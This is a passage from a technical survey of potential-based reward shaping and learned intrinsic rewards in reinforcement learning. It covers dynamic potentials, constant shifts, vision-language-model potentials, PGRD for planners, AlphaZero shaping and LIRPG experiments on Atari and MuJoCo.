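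In one test, a new DQN given only the potential reached the maximum return of 200 much sooner than an unshaped DQN, which did not reach it during the test. The same potential sped up learning for an agent that could apply any amount of force, although the meta-training had allowed only two actions, a fixed push to the left or right. In another test, the agent started from the whole meta-learned network and kept adapting the potential as it learned. It reached 200 after four gradient steps. An agent that started from the same network but used no shaping, as in the standard method model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), needed eight.

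The second experiment used grid maps in which only the goal gave a reward. The training set had 800 maps of 10 × 10 cells without obstacles and 4,000 maps of 8 × 8 cells with obstacles. Here the state contained the whole map, so the network could give each map its own potential. On a map it had not seen, the learned values rose towards the goal, though not quite symmetrically. Agents with shaping again learned faster than those without it in both kinds of test.

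The comparison with MAML is more informative about shaping because both agents were meta-trained. The unshaped DQN had never seen a related task, so its slower learning reflects the lack of both a potential and experience with thousands of earlier tasks. The gain justifies meta-training only if the agent will face many new tasks.

### Potentials that change during learning

The proof of policy invariance assumes a fixed potential, but most potentials in this section change as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that invariance can survive such changes. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the shaping reward must be

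F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s).

The agent evaluates s using the version of the potential from when it left s, and s' using the version from when it arrived at s'. On the next step, s' becomes the old state and the agent subtracts the same number Φₖ₊₁(s') it just added. The intermediate potentials therefore cancel as before, leaving only −Φ₀(s₀). This requires bounded potentials or, in tasks that end, a final potential of zero.

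Suppose that in the two-state task all potentials start at zero and Φ(M) rises to 10 just as the agent arrives at M. If the program uses the correct version of the potential at each step, the agent receives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering M and 10 − 10 = 0 for leaving it. Going right is worth 9 and going left is worth 1, as in the original task. If the program uses the old potential for entering M and the new one for leaving it, both rewards are 0, so going right is worth 0 and the agent does better by going left.

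Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can converge even if the potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had assumed. They tested this with random potentials that kept changing, but Adamczyk and colleagues point out that these experiments showed no improvement in performance. Devlin and Kudenko also extended the result to several agents learning together, where shaping preserves the Nash equilibria (the sets of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone).

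A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a choice of starting values, because those values cannot include later changes. It can also temporarily misrank actions. Suppose the agent last updated "left" in S when Φ(S) was 0, which gave it a value of 1. Φ(S) then rises to 9, and the agent updates "right" to 9 − 9 = 0. Left now looks better, until the agent tries it again and lowers its value to 1 − 9 = −8. Devlin and Kudenko note that a single agent recovers from such errors under the usual conditions for convergence.

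Bahrpeyma describes several ways in which modern systems depart from the theorem's assumptions, including replay. A DQN stores its transitions in a buffer and learns from random samples of them, so it combines steps from different stages of training. If the buffer keeps each shaping reward as first computed, the agent may learn from an early transition into M, when Φ(M) was 0, and a later transition out of M, when Φ(M) was 10. Both rewards were correct when the agent received them, but together they produce the error in the example above.

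Programs can recompute the stored rewards, and Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of doing so. Updating only the potential of s' and keeping the recorded potential of s breaks the cancellation, so the theorem no longer applies. Updating both with the current potential gives ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, which the original theorem of Ng and colleagues covers until the potential changes. The agent then faces a new shaped task. All these tasks have the same optimal policies, but neither theorem shows that an agent moving from one task to the next will learn an optimal policy.

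Some potentials depend on the learner's own parameters, as in bootstrapped reward shaping, so the reward for a given move depends on what the agent has learned so far. Treating this as a Markov decision process would require including the agent's parameters in the state. Bahrpeyma warns that invariance in this much larger process does not imply invariance in the original one. Adamczyk and colleagues avoid the problem by proving convergence directly, but their proof covers only tabular learning with small values of η, so it doesn't apply to their Atari agents.

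Neural networks add a difficulty even when the shaping rewards are correct. Changing the potential changes the values the network has to fit, and each update also alters its estimates for other states. The dynamic theorem identifies the best policies under the shaped reward but does not guarantee that a network will find them. In practice, the choice of potential can depend more on experiment than on theory. Deep Q-learning usually computes its targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, for stability, but Adamczyk and colleagues got much better results when they computed the potential from the fast-changing network.

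### The effect of a constant shift

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the constant can determine whether an agent learns within its training budget.

Their argument concerns the first update of each Q-value. If all Q-values start at Q₀, this update moves the Q-value towards R' + γQ₀, where R' is the shaped reward. The Q-value rises if R' is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if R' is smaller. Steps towards higher potentials should raise their Q-values and other steps should lower them, so that the agent repeats the steps towards higher potentials. But if the task gives a reward of −1 per step and Q₀ is 0, a small shaping reward leaves R' negative for both kinds of step, so both lower their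 Q-values.

Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential adds b to every reward, except on moves into a terminal state. Müller and Kudenko recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial Q-value and r is the task's usual reward per step. This cancels the effects of r and Q₀, so the sign of the original shaping reward determines whether the Q-value rises. Changing Q₀ would have a similar effect, but is hard to do in a neural network.

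Even V* does badly with the wrong starting values. Müller and Kudenko used it as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, where the shaped value of every optimal action is zero. When all Q-values started at 1, every action was a disappointment and the agent had to try each one many times. When they started at −1, any action that was only slightly bad looked like an improvement, so the agent repeated it. Neither agent converged in 100,000 steps. Starting at zero worked much better, and starting just below zero was best, since only an optimal action then raised its entry. (The paper gives this starting value as 0.01, but the argument requires −0.01.)

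They then tested the shift with a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and with each, only the recommended shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, again only the recommended shift helped, but the agent learned very quickly in some of the five runs and not at all in others. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the recommended b is 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Because the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the agent receives an extra 20 for ending the episode anywhere, including at the time limit. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

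The shift also mattered for DQN agents, tested with ten runs per setting. In the mountain car task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a reward of −1 per step. Agents solved this task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 was best, in line with the theory. In a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step, any b of zero or less helped, while positive values kept performance close to zero.

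Potentials that rise gradually, as value estimates usually do, can also penalise progress. If Φ(s) is positive and a step raises it by δ, the shaping reward is positive only if δ is greater than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. With V* as the potential, an optimal step that earns no reward in a deterministic task raises the potential by exactly this amount, so its shaped reward is zero. A learned estimate that rises slightly too slowly will therefore penalise optimal steps. Müller and Kudenko reduced the problem by using an exponential function of the original potential. The increase needed in the original potential then no longer depends on its current value, provided the new potential is shifted by the right constant.

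### Potentials from a vision-language model

A potential can also come from outside the agent's own experience of reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko get one from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. The user supplies only a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." Every 4,000 steps, the program gives the model 20 pairs of images from the agent's experience and prompts it to pick the image in each pair that is closer to the goal.

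A second, smaller network learns to give each image a score r, so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

The potential is the score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 0.9, except in terminal states, where it is zero. Because the potential stays below the goal reward of 1, reaching the goal is worthwhile even though the agent then gives up its accumulated potential.

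Müller and Kudenko tested this on simulated robot arms that received a sparse reward of 1 for each step the target object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They compared it with the sparse reward alone, a detailed hand-written reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned scores directly as a reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the sparse reward to the RL-VLM-F scores. They ran each setting five times.

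The potential improved on the sparse reward in all five main tasks, and it also beat the detailed reward on pressing a button. Adding the scores directly worked about as well for opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press the button, turn a stove knob and flip a light switch. This comparison is relevant to choosing between a potential and an unrestricted reward because both methods learned from the same kind of preferences and differed mainly in how they used them. An agent can collect a directly added score again at every step, so a wrong preference can permanently change which behaviour earns the most reward. However, the direct scores were not adjusted to increase the designer's return, as a meta-learned intrinsic reward would be.

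The preferences were often wrong. In tests on 10,000 image pairs per task, the models were right 75.3% of the time for the microwave and 59.4% for the button, but only 47.7% for a drawer and 48.5% for a door, where always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One of the two models chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever it showed. Even with near-random preferences for the drawer and the door, the potential did slightly better than the sparse reward.

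To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that had the right answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. On the door task, with 20 runs per setting, preferences that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. Below 50%, agents did worse than the sparse-reward baseline early in training, but they all overtook it later, even when every preference was wrong.

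This last result suggests that some of the benefit doesn't come from the information about the goal in the preferences. Müller and Kudenko suggest more efficient exploration as a cause, and their earlier work on shifts points to a possible mechanism. When γ is 0.99, a potential that stays near 0.45 everywhere gives a shaping reward of about −0.01 × 0.45 = −0.0045 per step. Actions the agent has tried then look slightly worse than those it hasn't, so it explores more. A test with a constant potential could show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

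Müller and Kudenko claim that the method preserves the optimal policies and therefore resists reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing the task. They rely on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to cover changes in the potential during training. But the theorem applies to rewards computed with the potentials in force when the agent made each move, whereas their program recomputes all the stored shaping rewards after each update of the potential. By Bahrpeyma's distinction, the agent therefore faces a series of tasks, each with a fixed potential. Each task has the right optimal policies, so wrong preferences do not make bad behaviour optimal in any of them, but there is no proof that the agent converges while the potential keeps changing. Müller and Kudenko say that the frequent changes may hinder convergence.

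## Potentials and unrestricted rewards trained by the same algorithm in planning agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, used one algorithm to tune a potential and an unrestricted reward for the same planners, in each case to raise the designer's return. Their comparison is an unusually direct test of how much restricting the reward to a potential reduces that return. Müller and Kudenko's robot arms learned a potential and a directly added score from the same preferences, but neither was adjusted to raise the designer's return.

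### A reward for a short-sighted planner

An earlier experiment shows how a different reward can make up for too little planning. In their 2010 paper, Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird looking for worms on a 3 × 3 grid with walls between the three rows. A worm lay at the right-hand end of one row. Eating it gave a designer's reward of 1, and a new worm appeared at the end of another row. The bird always knew where the worm was and learned from experience what its actions did, but it planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it had to look 8 steps ahead to find the reward. When it found no reward, it moved at random.

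The intrinsic reward was a weighted sum of the designer's reward and a recency bonus, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus made the bird search the grid systematically until a worm was within its planning range. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then measured the designer's reward over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

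The intrinsic reward helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as two extra planning steps would. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird did not plan, or at depths 8 and 9, where it already behaved optimally.

The same bonus also helped a bird that could plan without a depth limit but saw the worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, this bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, fewer than the 0.0060 it would have eaten moving at random. The best intrinsic reward raised the figure to 0.0745. An agent that also tracked the worm's possible locations ate 0.1153.

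### Policy gradient for reward design

A search over two weights is feasible, but a reward with hundreds of parameters needs a gradient. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD) to compute one. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour by a fixed procedure, so the parameters of the reward are indirectly parameters of the policy too. PGRD repeats five steps:

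1. The planner computes Q(s, a) for each action in the current state, using the training reward with its current parameters θ.
2. The agent picks an action at random with the soft-max probabilities μ(a|s) = exp(τQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(τQ(s, b)), where the sum is over all actions b. With a large τ it nearly always picks the action with the highest value.
3. The program computes how the logarithm of that probability changes with θ: ∇log μ(a|s) = τ[∇Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b|s)∇Q(s, b)].
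4. It adds the result to a fading record of earlier choices: z ← βz + ∇log μ(a|s), with β below 1.
5. The agent receives the designer's reward r, and the program updates the parameters with a learning rate α: θ ← θ + αrz.

The planner uses a soft-max because always taking the best action would make it switch abruptly between actions as θ changed, leaving no useful gradient. The gradient of Q is about as easy to compute as Q itself. If the training reward is a table, the gradient for each entry is the expected discounted number of times the plan uses that entry.

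In the two-state task with τ = 1 and β = 0.9, the one-step planner's training reward for going right is θ, which starts at 0, and its training reward for going left stays at 1. The planner at first goes right with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, and when it does, z is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. By the time the agent collects 10 at M, z has decayed to 0.66, so θ rises by 6.6α. When the agent goes left, z is −0.27 and the designer's reward is 1, so θ falls by 0.27α. On average θ rises, and the planner ends up going right almost every time, even though its one-step lookahead doesn't reach the reward at M.

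Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD converges under certain technical conditions, usually to a local optimum. They also proved that a table with one reward for each state and action can produce any soft-max policy, even if the planner's model of the environment is wrong. Such a table can store the policy itself. At a planning depth of zero, the agent prefers the actions with the highest rewards, and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method.

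They confirmed this on a version of the bird's grid in which moves sometimes failed. With a full reward table, planners of every depth reached the optimal return, even when their model left out the walls between the rows. The wrong model made learning more than ten times slower, and the agent that did not plan, and so did not use the model, learned fastest.

### A potential as a value at the leaves

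A planner searches a tree of possible futures, and the leaves are the states where it stops. Chess programs have long made up for limited search depth by adding an estimated value L(s) at each leaf. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapted shaping to agents that learn a model. Sorg and colleagues later proved that shaping a limited-depth planner with a potential is equivalent to adding a leaf value.

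The proof uses the same cancelling sum as the proof of policy invariance. Let U be the designer's return along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_H through the tree. With a leaf value L, the path's score is U + γᴴL(s_H). Using L as the potential Φ instead subtracts L(s₀) from this score, and L(s₀) is the same for every path from the current state. Swapping a leaf value for the equivalent potential, or the reverse, therefore doesn't change how the planner ranks the paths.

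Two versions that rank paths equally can still behave differently in some approximate planners that also make choices inside the tree. They behave the same in the planners that Sorg and colleagues used, because their estimates at a state s inside the tree differ by the same amount, L(s), for every action, which leaves the choice there unchanged.

Unrestricted rewards can express preferences that no potential can. Suppose two paths lead from s₁ to s₃, one through s₂ and the other through s₄, and neither earns any designer's reward. With any potential, both have a return of γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁). An unrestricted reward gives them

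R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γR(s₂, a₂, s₃) and R(s₁, a₁, s₄) + γR(s₄, a₂, s₃),

which can be different numbers. Sorg and colleagues call this path dependence. In this example the designer has no reason to prefer either path, so path dependence is worth having only if the planner misjudges what lies along the way.

### Which planning errors a potential can correct

If the planner has the right model and averages exactly over all possible next states, so that limited depth is its only fault, the potential V* corrects that fault completely. With V* at the leaves, the best action one level up has a value of max 𝔼[R + γV*(s')], which is V*(s) by definition. The values are therefore correct at that level and at every level above it, up to the current state. The planner acts optimally at any depth of at least one, so an unrestricted reward cannot do better.

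This applies to the bird that could see the worm. Once its model was accurate, using V* as the potential would have made the recency bonus unnecessary. The practical advantage of the bonus was that it didn't require knowing V*.

Exact averaging is too slow for most problems. Sparse Sampling, a planner that Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, samples only a few next states for each action. Suppose a risky action leads to a cell worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a pit worth 0 otherwise, while a safe action is always worth 8.5. The risky action is better, with an average value of 9. A planner that draws two samples estimates the risky action's value as 10 with probability 0.81, 5 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.01. Even with perfect leaf values, it therefore wrongly picks the safe action 19% of the time. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates also makes the resulting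 value too high on average, and deeper trees compound both errors.

An unrestricted reward can remove this noise by giving 0 for the risky action and −0.5 for the safe one, whatever cell comes next. If every state has one action with a reward of 0 and the rest have negative rewards, the best continuation is always worth 0. The planner then ranks the actions correctly at any depth, whichever next states it samples.

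These rewards are the averages of the shaped rewards that V* would give. A potential cannot give these averages, because its reward depends on where the agent lands. Giving the pit and the safe cell similar potentials would reduce the noise, but the planner would then have little reason to avoid the pit elsewhere.

A table of this kind only redistributes reward among the possible next states, which Skalse and colleagues showed leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the dynamics are fixed. But PGRD is not restricted to such tables, and may also learn rewards that would mislead a better planner.

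UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, has a further source of error. It simulates a set number of paths from the current state and scores each action by the average return of the paths through it, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Early paths include bad moves that the agent would never make, and these lower the average. Sorg and colleagues call this search control bias.

Suppose going left leads to a cell with one move worth 10 and three moves into pits worth 0, while going right leads to a cell where all four moves are worth 5. Left is better because the agent can choose the good move. But after UCT has tried each move once, its averages are 2.5 for left and 5 for right. Further simulations gradually correct this ranking, while a bonus of more than 2.5 for going left corrects it at once. A potential can change only the values of the states where paths end, and it changes them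 for every path that ends there.

### The Marble Maze experiments

Sorg and colleagues tested these predictions in random, solvable 5 × 5 mazes with 8 pits and with the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal gave a designer's reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start. Falling into a pit also returned it to the start but gave no reward. In the noisy version, each move had a 0.2 probability of taking the agent sideways instead.

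The agents learned the maze's dynamics by counting what followed each action. Sorg and colleagues compared four ways of changing their reward.

| Added reward | What it can depend on | How it is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, by PGRD | State, action and next state | Gradient of the designer's return |
| Potential, by PGRD | One number per state | Gradient of the designer's return |
| Potential, by SARSA(λ) | One number per state | Estimated values |
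| Potential V* | One number per state | Exact solution of the maze |

Both PGRD versions started from the designer's reward, with τ = 100. SARSA(λ), a variant of Sarsa that passes each reward back over several earlier steps, learned Q-values from the designer's reward. The highest Q-value in each state became the potential.

The Sparse Sampling experiments used the noisy mazes, two samples per action and planning depths from 1 to 4, with 100 trials for each learning curve. At every depth, the unrestricted reward did better than both learned potentials and converged to near-optimal behaviour. The potentials became less useful as depth increased. Even V* worked better at depth 1 than at depth 3, although deeper planning helped the agents that used only the designer's reward.

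The UCT experiment used mazes without random moves, so sampling noise could not explain the results. The agents simulated 100 paths per decision and planned 1 to 15 steps ahead, with 50 trials for each curve. The unrestricted reward again came close to optimal at every depth. The potential trained by PGRD did better at depth 5 than at depth 15, and V* showed a similar decline.

At depth 5, the potential trained by PGRD also beat V*. So a potential adjusted to an imperfect planner's errors can do better than V*. Both agents used the same restricted form, so the gain came from the training signal.

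### How far the mazes support the conclusion

The unrestricted reward had far more parameters than the potential. In a maze of 25 cells, a potential has 25 parameters, while a reward table over states, actions and next states has 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500. At most 300 of these matter, even in the noisy mazes, because each action has no more than three possible outcomes, but that is still twelve times as many as the potential has. In a maze this small, the table can also store a good action for every cell, so PGRD may have achieved near-optimal results at every depth by learning a policy through the reward, with little help from the planner.

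Sorg and colleagues also chose the best learning rate for each curve from a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. They did this for both forms, so the tuning does not obviously favour either. However, the curves show PGRD's performance after tuning, not what a designer would get on a first attempt.

In the Sparse Sampling results, the potentials trained by PGRD did worse than those from SARSA(λ). Both methods could assign any number to any state, so PGRD failed to find a better potential that was available to it. The gap between PGRD's potentials and its unrestricted reward therefore overstates how much the restricted form hurts performance. The unrestricted reward also outperformed the SARSA(λ) potentials, which is better evidence of that effect, though the two differ in training signal as well as form.

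Sorg addressed the difference in parameters in his dissertation, using the board game Othello. Both forms had 64 weights, one for each square, and used them in a weighted sum that counted each black piece as +1 and each white piece as −1. The unrestricted reward added this sum for every board the agent reached, while the potential added only the change in the sum from one board to the next. The agent played black and used UCT with 100 simulated paths. Its opponent planned to the same depth with the designer's reward, which was 1 for a black win and 0.5 for a draw.

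The unrestricted reward had no advantage at a depth of 2 moves. At 16 moves it beat every potential, including one learned by self-play. At 32 moves it finished ahead only because the SARSA potential improved at first but got worse after about 15,000 games. That potential's best result was statistically indistinguishable from the unrestricted reward's best.

Path dependence can therefore help even with equal numbers of parameters, but it helped much less consistently than in the mazes. Sorg suggests that paths of 2 moves are too short for path dependence to matter, and that 100 simulations are too few to give usable estimates over 32 moves with either the potential or the unrestricted reward. He also expected a richer description of the board to help the unrestricted reward more than the potential.

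### Larger searches

Learning a reward takes computing time that the agent could spend on planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) compared agents given equal time per decision. In a small foraging grid, agents that learned their reward did better than agents using the designer's reward when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to plan deeper with the designer's reward, and an agent that planned 11 steps ahead behaved optimally.

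In Othello, learning a reward with PGRD nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest search setting. But agents with learned rewards and smaller searches outplayed conventional agents that used the same amount of time. Bratman and colleagues did not test potentials, so their results justify spending extra time to learn a reward but not choosing an unrestricted reward over a potential.

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) is the largest test of PGRD, covering 25 Atari games. A neural network took the last four screen images as input and produced a bonus for each action, which UCT added to the change in game score. The original PGRD's gradients were so noisy that the network's parameters could diverge, so Guo and colleagues subtracted a running average of the designer's reward before each update.

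UCT simulated 100 paths of 100 frames each. The agent chose an action every fourth frame, so each path contained 25 decisions. The network trained for up to 5,000 games or a million steps per title. Guo and colleagues then fixed the bonus and averaged the scores over 20 games. The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of the 25 titles. In four of them, including Breakout and Q*bert, the score was more than ten times as high. Planning took 300 milliseconds with the bonus and 200 without it.

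These results show that PGRD can work from screen images, without hand-made features or a table of states, but not that the reward needed to be path-dependent. The plain UCT agent had no values at its leaves, so it ignored everything beyond the 100th frame. A learned potential could have supplied some of that missing information, but Guo and colleagues did not include one.

AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, already has such leaf values. Its neural network estimates the outcome from each position at the edge of the search, and by the equivalence above this estimate acts as a potential learned from game results. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, tested whether a hand-made potential could speed up AlphaZero's training in Othello. The potential combined seven standard measures of a position, such as the number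 of available moves and control of the corners. They used it in two ways, by adding a shaping term to the search and by training the network to predict it as an extra task.

Boeckx and Neyt counted the training iterations needed to win 75% of games against Edax, a strong Othello program, at the highest level they used. Shaping only the search was slightly worse than ordinary AlphaZero. The extra prediction task helped slightly, but not always. Only the combination was consistently better, and its advantage shrank with more simulations per move. They suggest that a deeper search finds good strategies without guidance.

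Their shaping term also differs slightly from the one in the theorem. When the search reaches a new position, it adds 0.15 × [γΦ(leaf) − Φ(parent)] to the network's estimate, where the parent is the position one move earlier. Full shaping would add the differences along the whole path, so the parent's potential would cancel. Because it doesn't cancel here, the same position can get different bonuses depending on its parent. For example, if a position has a potential of 5 and γ is 1, the search adds 0.15 when the parent's potential is 4 and 0.6 when it is 1. The disappointing result for search shaping is therefore weak evidence against potentials in the strict sense. The study also doesn't show which form of reward is better, because it didn't include an unrestricted reward.

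## Intrinsic rewards learned alongside a policy on Atari and MuJoCo

PGRD adjusts the reward of a planner, which recomputes its behaviour from that reward at every decision. Most agents that learn from experience instead have a policy with its own parameters, built up over thousands of updates, so changing the reward affects only later updates. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) showed how to compute a meta-gradient for such an agent. Its algorithm, LIRPG ("learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient"), trains an unrestricted intrinsic reward and a policy together, in one run on one task.

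LIRPG applies to policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO. The policy π(a|s) is usually a neural network with parameters θ that assigns a probability to each action. After an episode, the simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the return Gₜ that followed it:

θ' = θ + α Σ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), summed over the steps t of the episode,

where α is the step size.

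### One update of the policy and the reward

The intrinsic reward r(s, a) comes from a separate network with parameters η, and a weight λ sets how much it counts. LIRPG repeats five steps:

1. The agent plays an episode with its current policy.
2. It updates the policy from θ to θ' by the rule above. The return Gₜ here is the discounted sum of the designer's reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward.
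3. The program computes how θ' would have differed under a slightly different intrinsic reward. Only the intrinsic part of Gₜ depends on η, so ∇_η θ' = αλ Σₜ [Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇_η r(sᵢ, aᵢ)] ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ).
4. It estimates ∇_θ' J, the gradient of the designer's return J with respect to the updated policy parameters. The intrinsic reward plays no part in this step.
5. By the chain rule, the product of these two gradients is ∇_η J, and the program moves η a small step β in that direction.

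The intrinsic reward for an event therefore rises if a higher reward would have pushed the policy in a direction that increases the designer's return.

A task with a single decision illustrates the arithmetic. Action A gives a task reward of 1 and action B gives 0. The policy has one parameter θ and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 both actions have probability 0.5. Both intrinsic rewards, r_A and r_B, start at 0, and α, β and λ are all 1.

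The expected training reward is p(1 + r_A) + (1 − p)r_B. Its slope with respect to the policy parameter θ is p(1 − p)(1 + r_A − r_B), which is 0.25 at the start, so θ moves from 0 to 0.25 and p rises to 0.562. By the same formula, adding a small amount x to r_A would have moved θ by a further 0.25x.

The designer's return is p, because only A earns the designer's reward. At θ' = 0.25 its slope is 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246. The gradient for r_A is therefore 0.25 × 0.246, or about 0.062, and the gradient for r_B is −0.062. After the reward update, A has an intrinsic reward of 0.062 and B one of −0.062. The next policy update is then 0.246 × 1.123 = 0.276, about 12% larger than the 0.246 that the designer's reward alone would have given.

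Step 4 would normally require a new episode played with the updated policy, which would double the experience the agent needs. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and correct for the change of policy by importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded action's contribution by its new probability divided by its old one. In the example, A had a probability of 0.5 when the agent chose it and now has 0.562, so each recorded choice of A counts 1.124 times. Half the recorded choices are A, with a return of 1 and a ∇log π of 0.438, which gives 0.5 × 1.124 × 0.438 = 0.246, as before. B's return is 0, so it adds nothing to this sum.

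In longer episodes this correction is approximate, because it adjusts for the action taken at each step but not for the different states the new policy would reach. It therefore relies on the policy changing little in one update.

### A direction but no target

Nothing in the update keeps the intrinsic reward close to the designer's. In the example, the gradient for r_A stays positive as long as the agent sometimes takes each action, so r_A keeps rising, though more slowly as the agent comes to prefer A. The intrinsic rewards for the two actions always change by equal and opposite amounts, so if both had started at 5, their average would stay at 5.

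The gradient is also no larger when the reward is badly wrong. Suppose r_B starts at 2, so the training reward favours B by 2 to 1. The policy parameter moves to −0.25, where the slope of p is again 0.246, and the corrections to the two rewards are again 0.062 and −0.062. It takes about a dozen such updates for A to have the higher training reward, and by then the probability of A has fallen to 0.22. If the policy started at θ = −5, where it almost always chooses B, the first correction would be about 0.00004.

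Devidze (2025), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived a simpler form of the gradient that makes the comparison with a potential clearer. For an agent that keeps a table of action preferences and looks only at the next reward, the meta-gradient is approximately proportional to

𝔼[μ(s, a) A(s, a) ∇_η(r(s, a) − r̄(s))].

μ(s, a) is how often the agent is in state s and takes action a, and r̄(s) is the policy's average intrinsic reward in s. A(s, a) is the action's advantage, which is the designer's return after taking it minus the policy's average. The update therefore raises the intrinsic reward for actions that are better than the policy's average and lowers it for those that are worse.

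Shaping with the potential V* gives rewards with a similar pattern, since the expected shaped reward of an action is then Q*(s, a) − V*(s). That difference has a definite value, and a program that learns V* can measure the error in its estimate. The meta-gradient, by contrast, supplies a sign and a rate of change relative to the agent's current policy, and it accounts for only one policy update ahead.

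*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) proposes a constraint that the policy trained on the sum of the intrinsic and designer's rewards must collect as much of the designer's reward as the best policy for that reward alone. LIRPG has no such constraint. Its reward network ends in a function that keeps each intrinsic reward between −1 and 1, which limits its size but not which behaviour it favours.

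### Fifteen Atari games

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method that reduces noise by comparing each return with a learned estimate. The reward network had nearly the same structure as the policy network, but it took the last four screen images and produced one reward for each action. Each update used five steps from each of 16 copies of the game, plus an estimate of the rewards that would follow.

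Each agent trained for 50 million steps on 15 Atari games, with five runs per setting. LIRPG scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than ten per cent on nine, with scores normalised by a human player's.

Zheng et al. also compared LIRPG with a simpler intrinsic reward, a constant bonus for every step the agent stays alive. LIRPG did better on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. To test whether it had merely learned a fixed preference for certain actions, they froze the networks from a good run on each game and recorded 100,000 further steps. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied widely during play, so it depended on what was on the screen. The agents also took actions with higher average intrinsic rewards more often, but this would happen with any reward that had trained them.

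Beating A2C on all 15 games is less impressive than it looks because of the tuning. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ, from 0.003 to 0.05, and four values of another weight used in training the reward network. They plotted the best result, while A2C kept its default settings. If they tried all 24 combinations, the intrinsic reward had no effect, and the results differed only by independent noise, the best of the 24 would still beat a single baseline with probability 24/25 on each game, and on all 15 games with probability 0.96¹⁵, or 54%. The nine larger gains are better evidence, though choosing the best setting inflates them too. The live bonus had less tuning, since its value came from tests on two games.

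The intrinsic reward can have a large influence even when λ is small. The program clipped the game's rewards to between −1 and 1, and in many games most steps earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, an intrinsic reward of 0.05 on every step adds up to a return of 5, as much as five immediate rewards of 1.

Zheng and colleagues chose games that A2C was already known to play well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. The results therefore apply to games where the agent finds the designer's reward without help.

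They did not test a learned potential. Bootstrapped reward shaping produced gains of more than 10% on a similar proportion of Atari games. But Adamczyk and colleagues used a different learner, shorter runs and fewer settings per game, so the two sets of results can't show which kind of reward is better.

### Five simulated bodies with delayed rewards

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which agents learn to control jointed bodies. Zheng and colleagues used five of its standard tasks: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. They made the tasks harder by withholding the designer's reward and giving the agent the accumulated total every 10, 20 or 40 steps, or at the end of the episode if that came first. A good movement and a stumble within the same interval then contribute to one total, and the agent has to work out which of them was responsible for the reward. An intrinsic reward is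 available at every step, so it could in principle separate the two.

The learner was PPO, with ten runs of a million steps per setting. With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG did better than plain PPO on four of the five tasks and worse on Ant. It also beat PPO with a live bonus on four tasks and matched it on HalfCheetah.

These results are stronger evidence than the Atari ones. Zheng and colleagues used the same LIRPG settings for all five tasks but chose the best of four live bonuses for each task. They did twice as many runs per setting as on Atari, and the loss on Ant suggests that they did not pick the tasks to suit the method. They did not explain that loss, and they acknowledged that more work was needed to find out when intrinsic rewards help.

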